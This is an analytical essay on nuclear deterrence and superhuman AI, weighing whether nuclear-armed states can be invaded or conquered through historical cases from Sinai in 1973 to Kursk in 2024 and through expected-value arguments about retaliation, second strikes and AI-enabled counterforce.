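# Nuclear deterrence and superhuman AI: whether a nuclear-armed state can be invaded, and what AI adds to its position

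## What does "uninvadable" mean, and what could AI change?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Strategists have argued since the early Cold War about how much safety these weapons provide. A newer dispute is about artificial intelligence. Some writers think a nuclear-armed state is already safe from invasion, so even a very powerful AI could add little to its position. Others expect such an AI to neutralize a rival's deterrent and give its owner control over every other state.

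The AI in this dispute is a hypothetical future system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Others write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and set the bar somewhat lower. The AI that matters for deterrence is one that outperforms human experts in nearly every field, including weapons research. Armed forces already use less capable tools. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to build AI into nuclear command and control, which comprises the sensors, people, procedures and communications a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch.

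### How deterrence works

Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an action by making the likely losses look too high, success too uncertain, or the penalty that would follow too severe. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave roughly this definition when she and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk. An ordinary army deters mainly by making an invasion likely to fail, while nuclear weapons deter mainly by threatening a penalty. An invader that won every battle on the ground might still have its capital destroyed.

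The threat of nuclear retaliation doesn't deter an invader that can destroy the defender's weapons before they are launched. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Ten warheads on a submarine that nobody can find may give a state more of this capability than a hundred at a single airfield. When two rivals both have it, each can destroy the other no matter who fires first. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction (MAD). *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) treats it as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s.

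MAD in its strict sense explains why neither side starts a nuclear war, but it does not by itself explain why neither side invades with conventional forces. If the invader also has nuclear weapons, a defender that uses its own against the invading army can expect to lose its cities in return, so its threat to use them is hard to believe. The usual answer, which Winter-Levy takes from the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, is that contests between nuclear-armed states depend more on resolve than on strength. Each government can raise the risk of nuclear use, including use by accident, without choosing destruction outright, and the government that cares less about the outcome has more reason to back down. A government fighting for its own territory or survival will usually care more than the invader.

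### Why a nuclear-armed state might already be safe

The strongest argument that AI adds little compares what an invader could gain with what it risks losing. If invading a nuclear-armed state carries a probability *p* of nuclear retaliation, and retaliation would inflict a loss *L*, the invasion makes sense only if the gain *G* is larger than *p* × *L*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government values a captured province at one unit and its own main cities at a thousand. A one-in-a-thousand risk of retaliation then wipes out the whole gain, and the risk is surely far higher when an army is marching on a nuclear power's capital. The defender therefore doesn't have to be certain to retaliate. It also doesn't need an army as good as the invader's, because a better invading army makes the gain more certain but doesn't make it larger than the loss.

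The same argument applies to AI. Better missiles, cheaper drones and quicker planning all raise the invader's chance of winning on the ground, but the threat of nuclear retaliation deters it regardless of those odds. A state with a survivable arsenal therefore stays safe from invasion even if its rival has superhuman AI and it has none. Acquiring such an AI itself would add little protection, because its risk of invasion is already close to zero.

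Present-day economic imbalances offer some support. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about fifteen times Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together at about a thousand times North Korea's. In both cases the richer side has had little success forcing the poorer one to give way on matters it cares about. This is evidence about economic and diplomatic pressure, but only indirect evidence about invasion, since it doesn't show who would have invaded whom without the weapons. Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, goes further and asks whether Russia would have attacked Ukraine at all if Ukraine had kept nuclear weapons after the Cold War. That can't be tested, and Jagannathan concedes that nuclear weapons do not prevent smaller wars and insurgencies.

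Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply the reasoning to a race for AI. They imagine that only one country has AGI, and that it can put the equivalent of tens of millions of brilliant scientists to work on hypersonic missiles and fly millions of autonomous combat drones. That country might win a conventional war against all others combined, but it could not safely invade rivals whose nuclear arsenals still work. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a United States that lost the race could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

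All of this depends on that condition, and Goldstein and Salib say they are unsure of it. An AI that could destroy the weapons beforehand or block the order to fire them would lower *p*, and one that could shoot the missiles down would lower *L*. Either would change the calculation in a way that a better army does not.

### Invasion and conquest

"Uninvadable" can mean safe from any invasion or only safe from conquest, and the argument supports the second meaning much better. Invasion is entering and holding any of a state's territory by force, even a strip of mountain or an uninhabited island. Conquest is taking a state's core territory or overthrowing its government. Conquest is much more likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, because a government about to fall has little left to lose, while the invader knows that a government that has lost only a border village would be risking nearly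 everything by using nuclear weapons.

So there is a strong case that a nuclear-armed state is unconquerable, but a much weaker one that it is literally uninvadable. Winter-Levy names territorial integrity and regime survival as the core interests on which coercion risks nuclear escalation. A large invasion threatens both, but a small land grab violates a state's territorial integrity without endangering its regime.

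*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, stresses how hard it is to predict when a demand stops being sub-nuclear, meaning small enough that the victim will not answer it with nuclear weapons. That decision depends on how leaders see the threat to their regime, on domestic politics and even on personal honour, so a government might tolerate great harm or react violently to a minor provocation. This uncertainty should lead a cautious invader to keep its demands well below the level it thinks would provoke a nuclear response. It may also tempt a patient invader to take a little at a time, with each step too small to be worth a nuclear war. Past attacks on nuclear-armed states offer evidence of how small an attack nuclear weapons can deter in practice.

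A state can be safe from conquest and still lose allies, trade and influence through other hostile acts. Air strikes, blockades and cyberattacks don't count as invasion or conquest because they take no territory. A war against a third country doesn't count either, because the territory at stake belongs to another state. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable.

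### Silos, submarines, and air and road forces

Whether a state can retaliate depends less on how many warheads it has than on how many would survive an attack, and that depends on what carries them.

Silos are reinforced underground shafts that hold long-range missiles. A rival knows where they are, but needs a nearly direct hit, preferably with a nuclear weapon, to be sure of destroying one. Pimpale adds that silos react faster than any other launcher and that their communications are the hardest to disrupt. That makes them well suited to launch on warning, which means launching when sensors indicate incoming missiles, before those missiles land.

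Submarines depend on concealment, because one that an attacker finds is vulnerable. They can stay submerged for months, in an ocean that blocks radar and distorts sound. Winter-Levy says one boat can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single submarine may have achieved nothing.

Bombers and mobile missile launchers depend on movement to survive. Bombers have to leave their bases before the attack arrives. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry and fire missiles, and in a crisis their crews can scatter them and hide them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Like submarines, they are hard to find but easy to destroy once an attacker knows exactly where they are.

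An advance against one type of launcher may not work against another. A missile precise enough to destroy a silo is useless against a submarine whose position is unknown. The United States therefore spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers, a combination strategists call the triad. It has no mobile launchers on land, which Winter-Levy attributes to public alarm at the idea of nuclear missiles on highways. Russia and China have silos, mobile launchers and submarines. The United Kingdom relies on submarines alone, and France, according to Pimpale, has no mobile launchers either.

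Arsenals also differ in size. An Arabic report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, whose title begins "Beijing sounds the alarm", cites a New York Times investigation and estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. By these figures, China has about 620 warheads and is expected to have close to 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia each have roughly 1,800 deployed. China has also built some 320 silos in its northern deserts. The smaller nuclear powers have far fewer warheads and, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, less developed triads. The claim that a nuclear-armed state is already safe is therefore most plausible for Russia and the United States, and needs more checking for a state with a few dozen warheads on one or two kinds of launcher.

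### Four things AI might change

The claim that AI adds little to a nuclear-armed state's position mixes several questions. One is whether AI would make the state itself safer from invasion. If the state is already almost completely safe, no technology can make it much safer. Most of the room for improvement is in defending against limited land grabs, where the nuclear threat is least believable and better conventional defences would help most.

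AI might also strengthen a nuclear-armed state's deterrent. The RAND scholar Edward Geist argues that AI may help those who hide weapons more than those who look for them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that would let deterrence hold. States could also use AI to defend their command networks against hackers. But Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, among leaders who must make decisions about nuclear weapons under stress. This bias could make a mistaken launch more likely, even if the arsenal can survive any attack.

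Safety and strength of deterrent are both defensive, but a state with perfectly secure borders may still want much more power of compellence, the use of threats to make another state do something. Goldstein and Salib expect that an AGI power whose rivals kept their arsenals would be much better at winning proxy wars, conflicts that nuclear rivals fight through or over third countries. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the rivals' arsenals stopped working, the AGI power could demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe.

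A rival's AI might also make a nuclear-armed state much less safe, and the state could lose its second-strike capability without having changed anything itself. The "already safe" argument does not rule this out, because it shows at most that a state's own AI cannot make it much safer. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that a rival's AI-enhanced systems could erode confidence in a state's ability to retaliate if they reliably found its submerged missile submarines. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, raise the same concern about mobile launchers and bombers, which a combination of new technologies could keep under persistent surveillance.

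According to Al Bayan, Chinese researchers fear that American AI could find, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles before Beijing could respond. A government facing that threat could badly want its own AI to keep the safety it has, even if it accepted that the AI would never make it much safer than it is today.

### Sub-nuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority, and how much AI could do for compellence, or against a rival, depends on which one it provides. Sub-nuclear dominance is overwhelming superiority that leaves the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. The dominant state can outproduce, outspy and outfight its rival on every issue except those over which the rival would use nuclear weapons rather than give way. A strategic monopoly is superiority that also cancels the nuclear deterrent, so that exception no longer applies.

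Some of the weapons that people expect from super-powerful AI would leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact, while others would cancel it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from writers who predict that the first state to build such an AI will dominate the rest. Coordinated drone swarms and a sudden surge in industrial capacity would, on their own, bring sub-nuclear dominance. Cyberattacks that completely disabled a rival's means of retaliation would bring a strategic monopoly. But enough industrial capacity could also cancel the deterrent without any new kind of weapon, since one prediction is that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

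A strategic monopoly over every rival at once is close to what much of this literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed states. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines it as the ability to incapacitate all other states' nuclear forces simultaneously without suffering "unacceptable damage" in return. The threshold therefore depends on how much damage a government will accept, and one willing to lose two cities would reach it sooner than one unwilling to lose any. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage an AI project that seems to be heading for unilateral dominance, so a state might be stopped before it reaches the threshold.

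### Three positions

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even very large economic and military advantages from AI will not let one state completely dominate another, as long as nuclear-armed states keep a secure second strike. They think this condition is likely to hold, but not certain. The title of a summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, includes the qualifier "(probably)".

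Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, and Pimpale argue that a large enough lead in AI overcomes nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make weapons research and manufacturing cheap enough to make a disarming first strike realistic. Such a strike would destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

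*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence only gives a nuclear-armed state time. A state that uses this time to develop its own AI and better protect its arsenal can probably hold out, but one without the means to do this will eventually lose its independence despite its warheads.

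## Have nuclear-armed states been invaded?

At least four times since 1945, a foreign army has entered and held land that a nuclear-armed state controlled. In three of those cases, the invaders had no nuclear weapons. None of the invaders tried to take the defender's capital or overthrow its government, and no defender used a nuclear weapon. A nuclear-armed state can therefore be invaded, but these cases don't show that one can be conquered.

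The first four rows of the table are invasions. The last four are border fighting or strikes.

| Attack | Land entered | Attacker's aim | Nuclear signals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria against Israel, October 1973 | Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967 | Retake some land and force negotiations | Israeli leaders dropped hints before the war | Israel counterattacked; Egypt kept a foothold and later recovered Sinai by treaty |
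| Argentina against the United Kingdom, April 1982 | Falkland Islands | Occupy the islands, then negotiate over sovereignty | No open threat; British ships reportedly carried nuclear depth bombs | Britain retook the islands in June |
| Pakistan against India, spring 1999 | Heights near Kargil, in Indian-held Kashmir | Threaten a supply road and shift the dividing line | Pakistani officials alluded to their arsenal | Pakistan lost the heights by late July |
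| Ukraine against Russia, from August 2024 | Part of Russia's Kursk region | Create a buffer zone and capture prisoners to exchange | Unusually few at the time; Russia later revised its doctrine | Russia retook nearly all the land by spring 2025 |
| China against the Soviet Union, March 1969 | A river island that both claimed | Contest the border | Soviet hints of a strike on Chinese nuclear sites | Border talks that autumn |
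| Iran against Israel, 2024 | None | Retaliate for Israeli attacks | No open Israeli threat | Israel and its partners shot down most of the weapons |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | None | India: punish militant groups; Pakistan: retaliate | Almost none | Ceasefire after four days |
| Iran against Israel, 2026 | None | Retaliate for American and Israeli strikes | No open Israeli threat | Some missiles got through Israel's defences |

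*Kursk Offensive Marks First Time A Nuclear Power Territorially Invaded* (The Lowdown Blog, 2024) describes the Ukrainian attack as the first invasion and occupation of a declared nuclear power. That is too strong, since Britain was a declared nuclear power when Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, and so was India when Pakistan sent troops into Kashmir in 1999. But Kursk is the only one of the four invasions that took undisputed home territory. The Falklands are a distant overseas territory, Kashmir is disputed, and Israel had captured Sinai and the Golan six years before it had to defend them in 1973. Kursk is therefore the hardest test of the idea that nuclear weapons protect a state's borders.

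### Egypt crosses the Suez Canal

Israel has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons, but Egypt's leaders knew about them well before 1973. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (Paul, 1995) cites one account that Israel then had 20 to 25 weapons and missiles that could reach every major Arab capital. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and others had hinted at the arsenal in public. Dayan thought it would help hold off an Arab attack until the early 1980s, because the Arab states would need at least ten years to build their own bomb.

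President Anwar Sadat and his advisers expected Israel to use nuclear weapons if an attack hit the population of Tel Aviv and put the Israeli heartland in grave danger. They did not expect it to use them to defend Sinai, a desert peninsula that Israel might give up on the right diplomatic terms.

So Egypt planned a small war in which its army would cross the canal, destroy the Bar-Lev line, a chain of Israeli fortifications on the far bank, and then dig in. The plan limited the fighting to within about 20 miles of the canal and to three weeks, which Egypt's leaders thought would give the United States and the Soviet Union enough time to step in and force negotiations. Paul thinks Sadat used his earlier contacts with Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, to let Israel know how little territory he meant to take. Some senior Egyptians had wanted Soviet nuclear weapons in Egypt, or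 at least a Soviet guarantee, but Moscow refused and Sadat went ahead without either.

It is hard to say how much of this restraint Israel's arsenal caused. Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, wrote that his forces could manage only a limited attack and could not have driven the Israelis out of Sinai. If they could advance only a few miles, no nuclear threat was needed to stop them there. Israel's weapons did not deter the attack, and they may not have deterred anything else Egypt was capable of doing.

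Israel's army recovered in less than two weeks, after which Israel had little reason to use its nuclear weapons. The danger was greater at the start, when Syrian tanks were advancing across the Golan Heights towards Israel itself. Decades later Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to an Israeli minister, told the historian Avner Cohen that Dayan had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration on the second day of the war, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir had refused. This is one man's recollection. If it is right, Sadat's advisers correctly judged Israel's threshold for nuclear use, but the war came closer to it than they expected.

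### Distant islands and mountain heights

Argentina's military government also considered nuclear retaliation and dismissed it. Paul reports that the junta thought that both superpowers would prevent Britain from using a nuclear weapon over a remote group of islands, and that Britain would face worldwide anger if it used one. Some of the British ships that sailed south reportedly carried nuclear depth bombs, perhaps only because the navy had no time to unload them.

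Britain's nuclear arsenal did not prevent Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's junta correctly expected that Britain would not use nuclear weapons. Its diplomats predicted that Britain would cut diplomatic relations and impose sanctions but would not fight, and the British government gave no strong warning until two days before the landing. Britain did fight, and it retook the islands with a conventional task force.

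Kargil was different because the invader had nuclear weapons too. India and Pakistan had both tested them the year before. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026), describes how Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. They occupied heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet above the road that links Srinagar to Ladakh, where India faces China. Pakistan claimed that the intruders were Kashmiri militants. Sood thinks Pakistan's army was treating its nuclear weapons as "strategic immunity" that would let it take land without risking a full-scale Indian response.

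India responded, but within limits. Its infantry attacked uphill, and its air force joined in with orders not to cross the Line of Control. On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", and two days later a spokesman said the secretary hadn't meant nuclear weapons. American intelligence reportedly picked up signs of nuclear preparations, which Pakistan's army chief denied. India continued its counterattack anyway. By July Pakistan was losing ground, China was advising a return to the earlier positions, and President Bill Clinton had told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Pakistan should withdraw. Pakistan's arsenal may have kept India from widening the war, but it did not let Pakistan keep the heights.

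### Ukraine enters Kursk

Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024, in what Kyiv Post called the biggest invasion of Russia since the Second World War. On 19 August, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy claimed that Ukraine controlled more than 1,250 square kilometres and 92 settlements. Pavel Baev estimates in PONARS Eurasia's *Newly Found Reductionism in Nuclear Deterrence Russian Style* that Russia lost about 5 percent of the region.

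Few specialists had expected Ukraine to invade Russia. James Davis, a political scientist quoted in United24 Media's *Ukraine's Kursk Operation Has Challenged Global Views on Nuclear Deterrence, Says WSJ*, said his field "really didn't think a nonnuclear power would invade a nuclear power." Russian strategists had given them grounds for that belief. *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence* (Minic, 2025) shows that between 1993 and 2003 Russian military theory came to support nuclear first use in conventional wars of any scale, even from the outset. The official threshold was higher when Ukraine attacked. The 2020 doctrine reserved nuclear use for responding to a nuclear attack or a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Atlantic Council's *Moscow escalates nuclear threats as Ukraine erases Russia's red lines*.

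Ukraine's leaders evidently believed the real threshold was higher than Russia's warnings implied. In a speech to Ukrainian diplomats, *Our Collective Efforts Determine What Weapons Are in the Hands of Our Warriors* (2024), Zelenskyy said that many people abroad would have called the Kursk operation impossible because it crossed the strictest of Russia's red lines, so Kyiv had told nobody about its preparations. He said the idea of red lines had crumbled. He had a motive for saying so, because he was asking allies to let Ukraine fire their long-range weapons deep into Russia.

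Ukraine kept its Kursk operation small. Zelenskyy's stated goals were to clear Russian forces from the border opposite Ukraine's Sumy region and to capture soldiers whom Ukraine could exchange for its own prisoners. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that it had no interest in keeping the land. President Vladimir Putin also saw the attack as limited, so he had little reason to fear for his regime. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Ukraine's Kursk Incursion Tells Us About Putin's Russia* (2024), he told officials on 12 August that Ukraine apparently wanted a better negotiating position.

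Russia's nuclear signalling became quieter. Putin ordered a "counter-terrorist operation", and commentators who had spent a year calling for nuclear strikes now insisted on conventional means. Baev adds that the missile forces stayed idle and that Russia cut short an exercise of its shorter-range nuclear units.

Baev calls the reasons for this restraint unclear, but there are several plausible explanations. He suspects that Putin expected the attack to exhaust Ukraine's reserves within weeks and fail on its own. The National Interest's *Escalation Without Nuclear War* argues that Ukraine, a middle-sized country holding a border strip, was too weak to threaten Moscow. In VCDNP's *The Battle of Kursk and the Potential for Escalation* (2024), Nikolai Sokov describes nuclear weapons as a last resort that Russia would consider only if its regime were at risk along with its sovereignty and territory.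 Even then, he expects the Kremlin to escalate with conventional forces first. Russia also had a practical reason for restraint, since a nuclear weapon aimed at the Ukrainian troops would have exploded among Russian villages.

An earlier crisis helps to choose between these explanations. In autumn 2022, when Ukrainian forces had trapped Russian troops near Kherson, in Ukraine, American intelligence judged the risk of nuclear use dangerously high. Two years later, with Ukrainian troops inside Russia, Baev saw little alarm in Washington or Brussels. So the danger was apparently greater when Russia faced the collapse of an army in Ukraine than when it lost some of its own villages. This suggests that the threshold for nuclear use depended more on the scale of the loss than on where it happened.

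Russia then tried to restore the credibility of its nuclear threat. A deputy foreign minister confirmed on 1 September that Moscow was revising its nuclear doctrine. The version issued late in 2024 permits first use in response to a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus. *The Zapad-2025 Theater Military Exercise* (Schneider 2025) counts three paragraphs in it that tie nuclear weapons to Russian sovereignty and territorial integrity. But Ukrainian troops were still in Kursk when the new doctrine took effect, and Russia drove them out with conventional forces, helped by North Korean soldiers.

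The attack may have been dangerous even though Ukraine avoided nuclear retaliation. O'Brien (2024) observes in *The new red line* that, according to wargames and academic models, Ukraine's repeated defiance should already have caused a nuclear war. The models may be wrong, or Ukraine may have run a real risk and been lucky, and we can't tell which from a single case.

### Fighting that took no territory

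In 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri river. The fighting shows that two nuclear-armed states may start shooting over very little. China had tested its first nuclear weapon five years earlier, and the Soviet arsenal was much larger. Over the following months Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites, which probably helped bring China to talks that autumn. The threat of nuclear use may have limited the conflict after the ambush, although Soviet nuclear weapons had not deterred the ambush itself.

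Iran's attacks on Israel were much larger. It fired more than 300 drones and missiles in April 2024 and roughly 200 ballistic missiles that October. An analysis on the blog Diplomatizzando describes Iran's next attack, in June 2025, as the largest yet on a nuclear power's homeland. Iran launched it in response to a raid by 200 Israeli aircraft.

The conflict resumed in 2026. The United States joined Israel in striking Iran on 28 February, according to the Arms Control Association, and in March Iran targeted the reactor at Dimona that produces Israel's plutonium. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, notes that even then Israeli officials said nothing that sounded like a nuclear threat. Iran could not occupy Israel with missiles alone, and Israel could respond with conventional forces.

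India and Pakistan exchanged heavier fire in May 2025 than in any crisis since Kargil. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Kashmir, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, then told Pakistan's military that the operation was over. Pakistan retaliated, and by 10 May India was hitting airfields deep inside Pakistan. But both air forces stayed in their own airspace, and neither army tried to take territory. Neither government made nuclear threats. Washington had called the war none of its business, but within a day American officials were pressing both sides for a ceasefire, partly because of a report that Pakistan was about to convene the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister later denied the report.

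In June 2025 Ukraine struck Russia's nuclear forces themselves, using short-range drones that its agents launched from trucks parked near Russian air bases. By Ukraine's count, which the *Foreign Affairs* essay repeats, the drones destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. Russia had warned in 2024 that an attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response, but it responded by firing 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv, all with conventional warheads. The loss was embarrassing, but Russia's silos and submarines were untouched, so it could clearly still retaliate against a nuclear attack.

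These episodes suggest that a nuclear threat cannot prevent air raids and sabotage, but they don't support the essay's broader conclusion that "nuclear deterrence is not working." The essay itself notes that Russia has not attacked NATO territory throughout the war, and that NATO countries have been cautious about how quickly they increase their help to Ukraine. Both sides have taken care to avoid a conflict with each other, which could threaten the survival of the states involved.

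### Why the threat covers conquest better than a border village

A nuclear threat works only if the defender would plausibly carry it out, and that depends on what the invader is taking. Let *S* be the value of what the defender could lose, *q* the chance that using nuclear weapons would save it, and *C* the harm the defender would suffer from using them. Nuclear use makes sense for the defender only if *q* × *S* exceeds *C*.

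Suppose, again for illustration, that a border strip is worth 1 unit to the defender and its government's survival is worth 1,000. Using nuclear weapons would do the defender 50 units of harm and would save what is under attack half the time. The average benefit would be 0.5 units for the strip and 500 for the government. An invader can see this too, so it fears nuclear retaliation if it threatens the government but not if it takes the strip. Having more warheads doesn't help protect the strip, because the invader already believes the defender can destroy it but doubts that the defender would.

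The cost *C* is high even when the invader can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Avey's *Tempting Fate* lists the reasons: nuclear use may destroy what the two sides are fighting over, harm friendly or neutral countries, turn other governments against the defender, draw new states into the war and encourage others to build nuclear weapons. If the invader has nuclear weapons, *C* also includes the risk to the defender's own cities.

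Avey argues that states without nuclear weapons understand this, so they try to identify the defender's thresholds for nuclear use and stay below them. A strong attacker must show much more restraint than a weak one, because a strong conventional army endangers the defender's survival and leaves it fewer ways to win without nuclear weapons. If that is right, an army with an overwhelming conventional lead, including a lead gained through AI, might provoke nuclear use with the kind of advance that Russia tolerated from Ukraine.

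Paul explains the same behaviour by emphasising the nuclear taboo, an unwritten rule against using the weapons, especially against a country that has none. The two explanations overlap, since Avey lists the anger that breaking the taboo would provoke among the drawbacks. But if attackers relied on the taboo alone, they would have little reason to keep their aims small. Sadat and the Argentine junta were both reassured by the limited stakes as well as the taboo, which favours Avey's explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Egypt, at least, couldn't have done much more even if it had wanted to.

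The standoff between India and Pakistan that began in December 2001 is better evidence that nuclear weapons deter large invasions. After militants attacked the Indian parliament that month, India mobilised its army and nearly a million Indian and Pakistani soldiers faced each other across the border, but India did not invade. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, later said he had been "fairly certain" that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if Indian troops crossed the border, although he doubted that it would carry out the threat. India also had other reasons to hold back. Its reserve formations took over a month to reach the border, by which time Pakistan was ready for them, and American diplomats were pushing hard for a settlement.

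India has since looked for attacks small enough to avoid nuclear retaliation, and has gradually made them bigger. In 2016 it sent soldiers across the Line of Control for one night. In 2019 it bombed a camp beyond Kashmir, and in 2025 it fired missiles at targets across Pakistan. Each time it said its goals were limited. Pakistan's nuclear weapons still seem to deter a full-scale Indian invasion, but they deter smaller attacks much less than they did in 2002.

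### When the attacker cares more

A defender's usual advantage in resolve can disappear. Ukraine was fighting for its existence when it entered Kursk, and Sood gives this as the reason it ignored Russia's nuclear threats. Egypt wanted Sinai back more than Israel needed to keep it. An attacker trying to recover its own territory, or to survive a war that the nuclear power started, may accept risks that an ordinary conqueror would avoid.

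A defender would normally regain its advantage in resolve if its core territory were invaded. If Ukraine had been able to march on Moscow, Russia's leaders would have been the ones fighting for survival. Resolve therefore protects the same things as a believable nuclear threat, and both leave outlying territory less protected.

### The stability-instability paradox

If two rivals both have a secure second strike and know it, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war. Each may then feel freer to start a conventional war, because it expects the fighting to stay conventional. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which stability at the nuclear level produces instability below it.

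Kargil is the standard example of a conventional war between nuclear-armed states. In 1999, about a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control. But if an attacker can fight a conventional war without much risk of nuclear retaliation, so can the defender. India counterattacked despite Pakistan's arsenal, and won because it was stronger on the ground.

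The paradox doesn't obviously apply to Kursk, since Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling*, a study of the wars of 2025, argues that it can still apply through allies, because the nuclear balance between the great powers behind each side limits how far such a war can go. This may help to explain Russian caution towards NATO. It is less helpful in explaining why Russia didn't use nuclear weapons on the Ukrainians in Kursk. The low stakes and the serious consequences of nuclear use are enough to explain that.

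### The nuclear revolution and its critics

Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorists of the nuclear revolution, thought nuclear weapons had changed international politics more deeply than the paradox implies. Jervis argued that states which can destroy each other will act with restraint, and Sood summarises him as concluding that war between nuclear powers had become "unthinkable". Waltz thought a small force was enough to show that a state would resist an attack, and that fighting beyond that point served no purpose. In their view, winning a conventional battle against a nuclear-armed state brings little benefit because nobody can be sure the war will stay conventional.

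Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute this in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They point out that nuclear powers have kept competing for allies, territory and military advantage, and argue that this is rational because a secure arsenal may not stay secure. According to Avey, they have also found that the United States benefited significantly in crises from its nuclear lead over the Soviet Union in the early Cold War.

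The two sides disagree less about invasion than their debate suggests. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999 and again in May 2025, which counts against the claim that nuclear-armed states don't fight each other. But both conflicts stayed limited and ended quickly, which is roughly what we would expect if both governments feared escalation. Neither side of the debate can point to a nuclear-armed state that lost its core territory to an invader. They disagree mainly about how much a state can gain from smaller attacks and whether arsenals can be kept safe from a rival determined to destroy them.

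*Threading the Needle*, a recent article in the *Texas National Security Review*, proposes two conditions for one nuclear-armed state to force concessions from another with smaller, conventional attacks. The attacker must be able to win a limited battle without crossing the thresholds that would make the war escalate, and it must have a strong second strike, so that the loser can't escape defeat by threatening nuclear use. The loser must then either concede or escalate to something even worse.

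An attacker can limit where it fights, what it targets, how many forces it commits or how long the operation lasts. It might avoid submarine bases, for example, because striking them could look like the start of an attack on the other side's nuclear forces. But every limit also makes victory harder, so the article predicts that this kind of coercion will rarely succeed.

By this standard, Pakistan failed the first condition at Kargil. It kept the operation small but couldn't hold the heights against an Indian counterattack. To deter limited attacks by a stronger India, Pakistan has since deployed the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometres, for use against an Indian army advancing across the border. The missile makes nuclear use more believable in a limited war, which lowers the threshold India must stay below. It also makes nuclear war more likely if India misjudges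 that threshold.

### What the statistics can and cannot show

Statistical studies give little support to the idea that nuclear weapons prevent attacks in general. Paul cites one by Daniel Geller, who examined 393 international confrontations between 1946 and 1976. Geller found no sign that nuclear weapons made the other side less willing to escalate when only the defender had them.

Avey reports a similar result for wars. One widely used list contains sixteen wars between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between states that both lacked nuclear weapons. Nine of today's roughly 190 states have nuclear weapons, which gives 1,629 pairs with one nuclear-armed state and 16,290 pairs with none. Using those present-day numbers as a rough guide, the rate of war per pair was about eight times higher when one state was nuclear-armed.

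Countries such as the United States and the Soviet Union had interests and troops all over the world, and would have fought more wars than Paraguay with or without nuclear weapons, so the total of sixteen wars doesn't show that nuclear weapons cause wars. It is also very weak evidence of how well they protect a homeland, because many of the wars took place far from the nuclear state's own territory, and in some of them the nuclear state was the invader.

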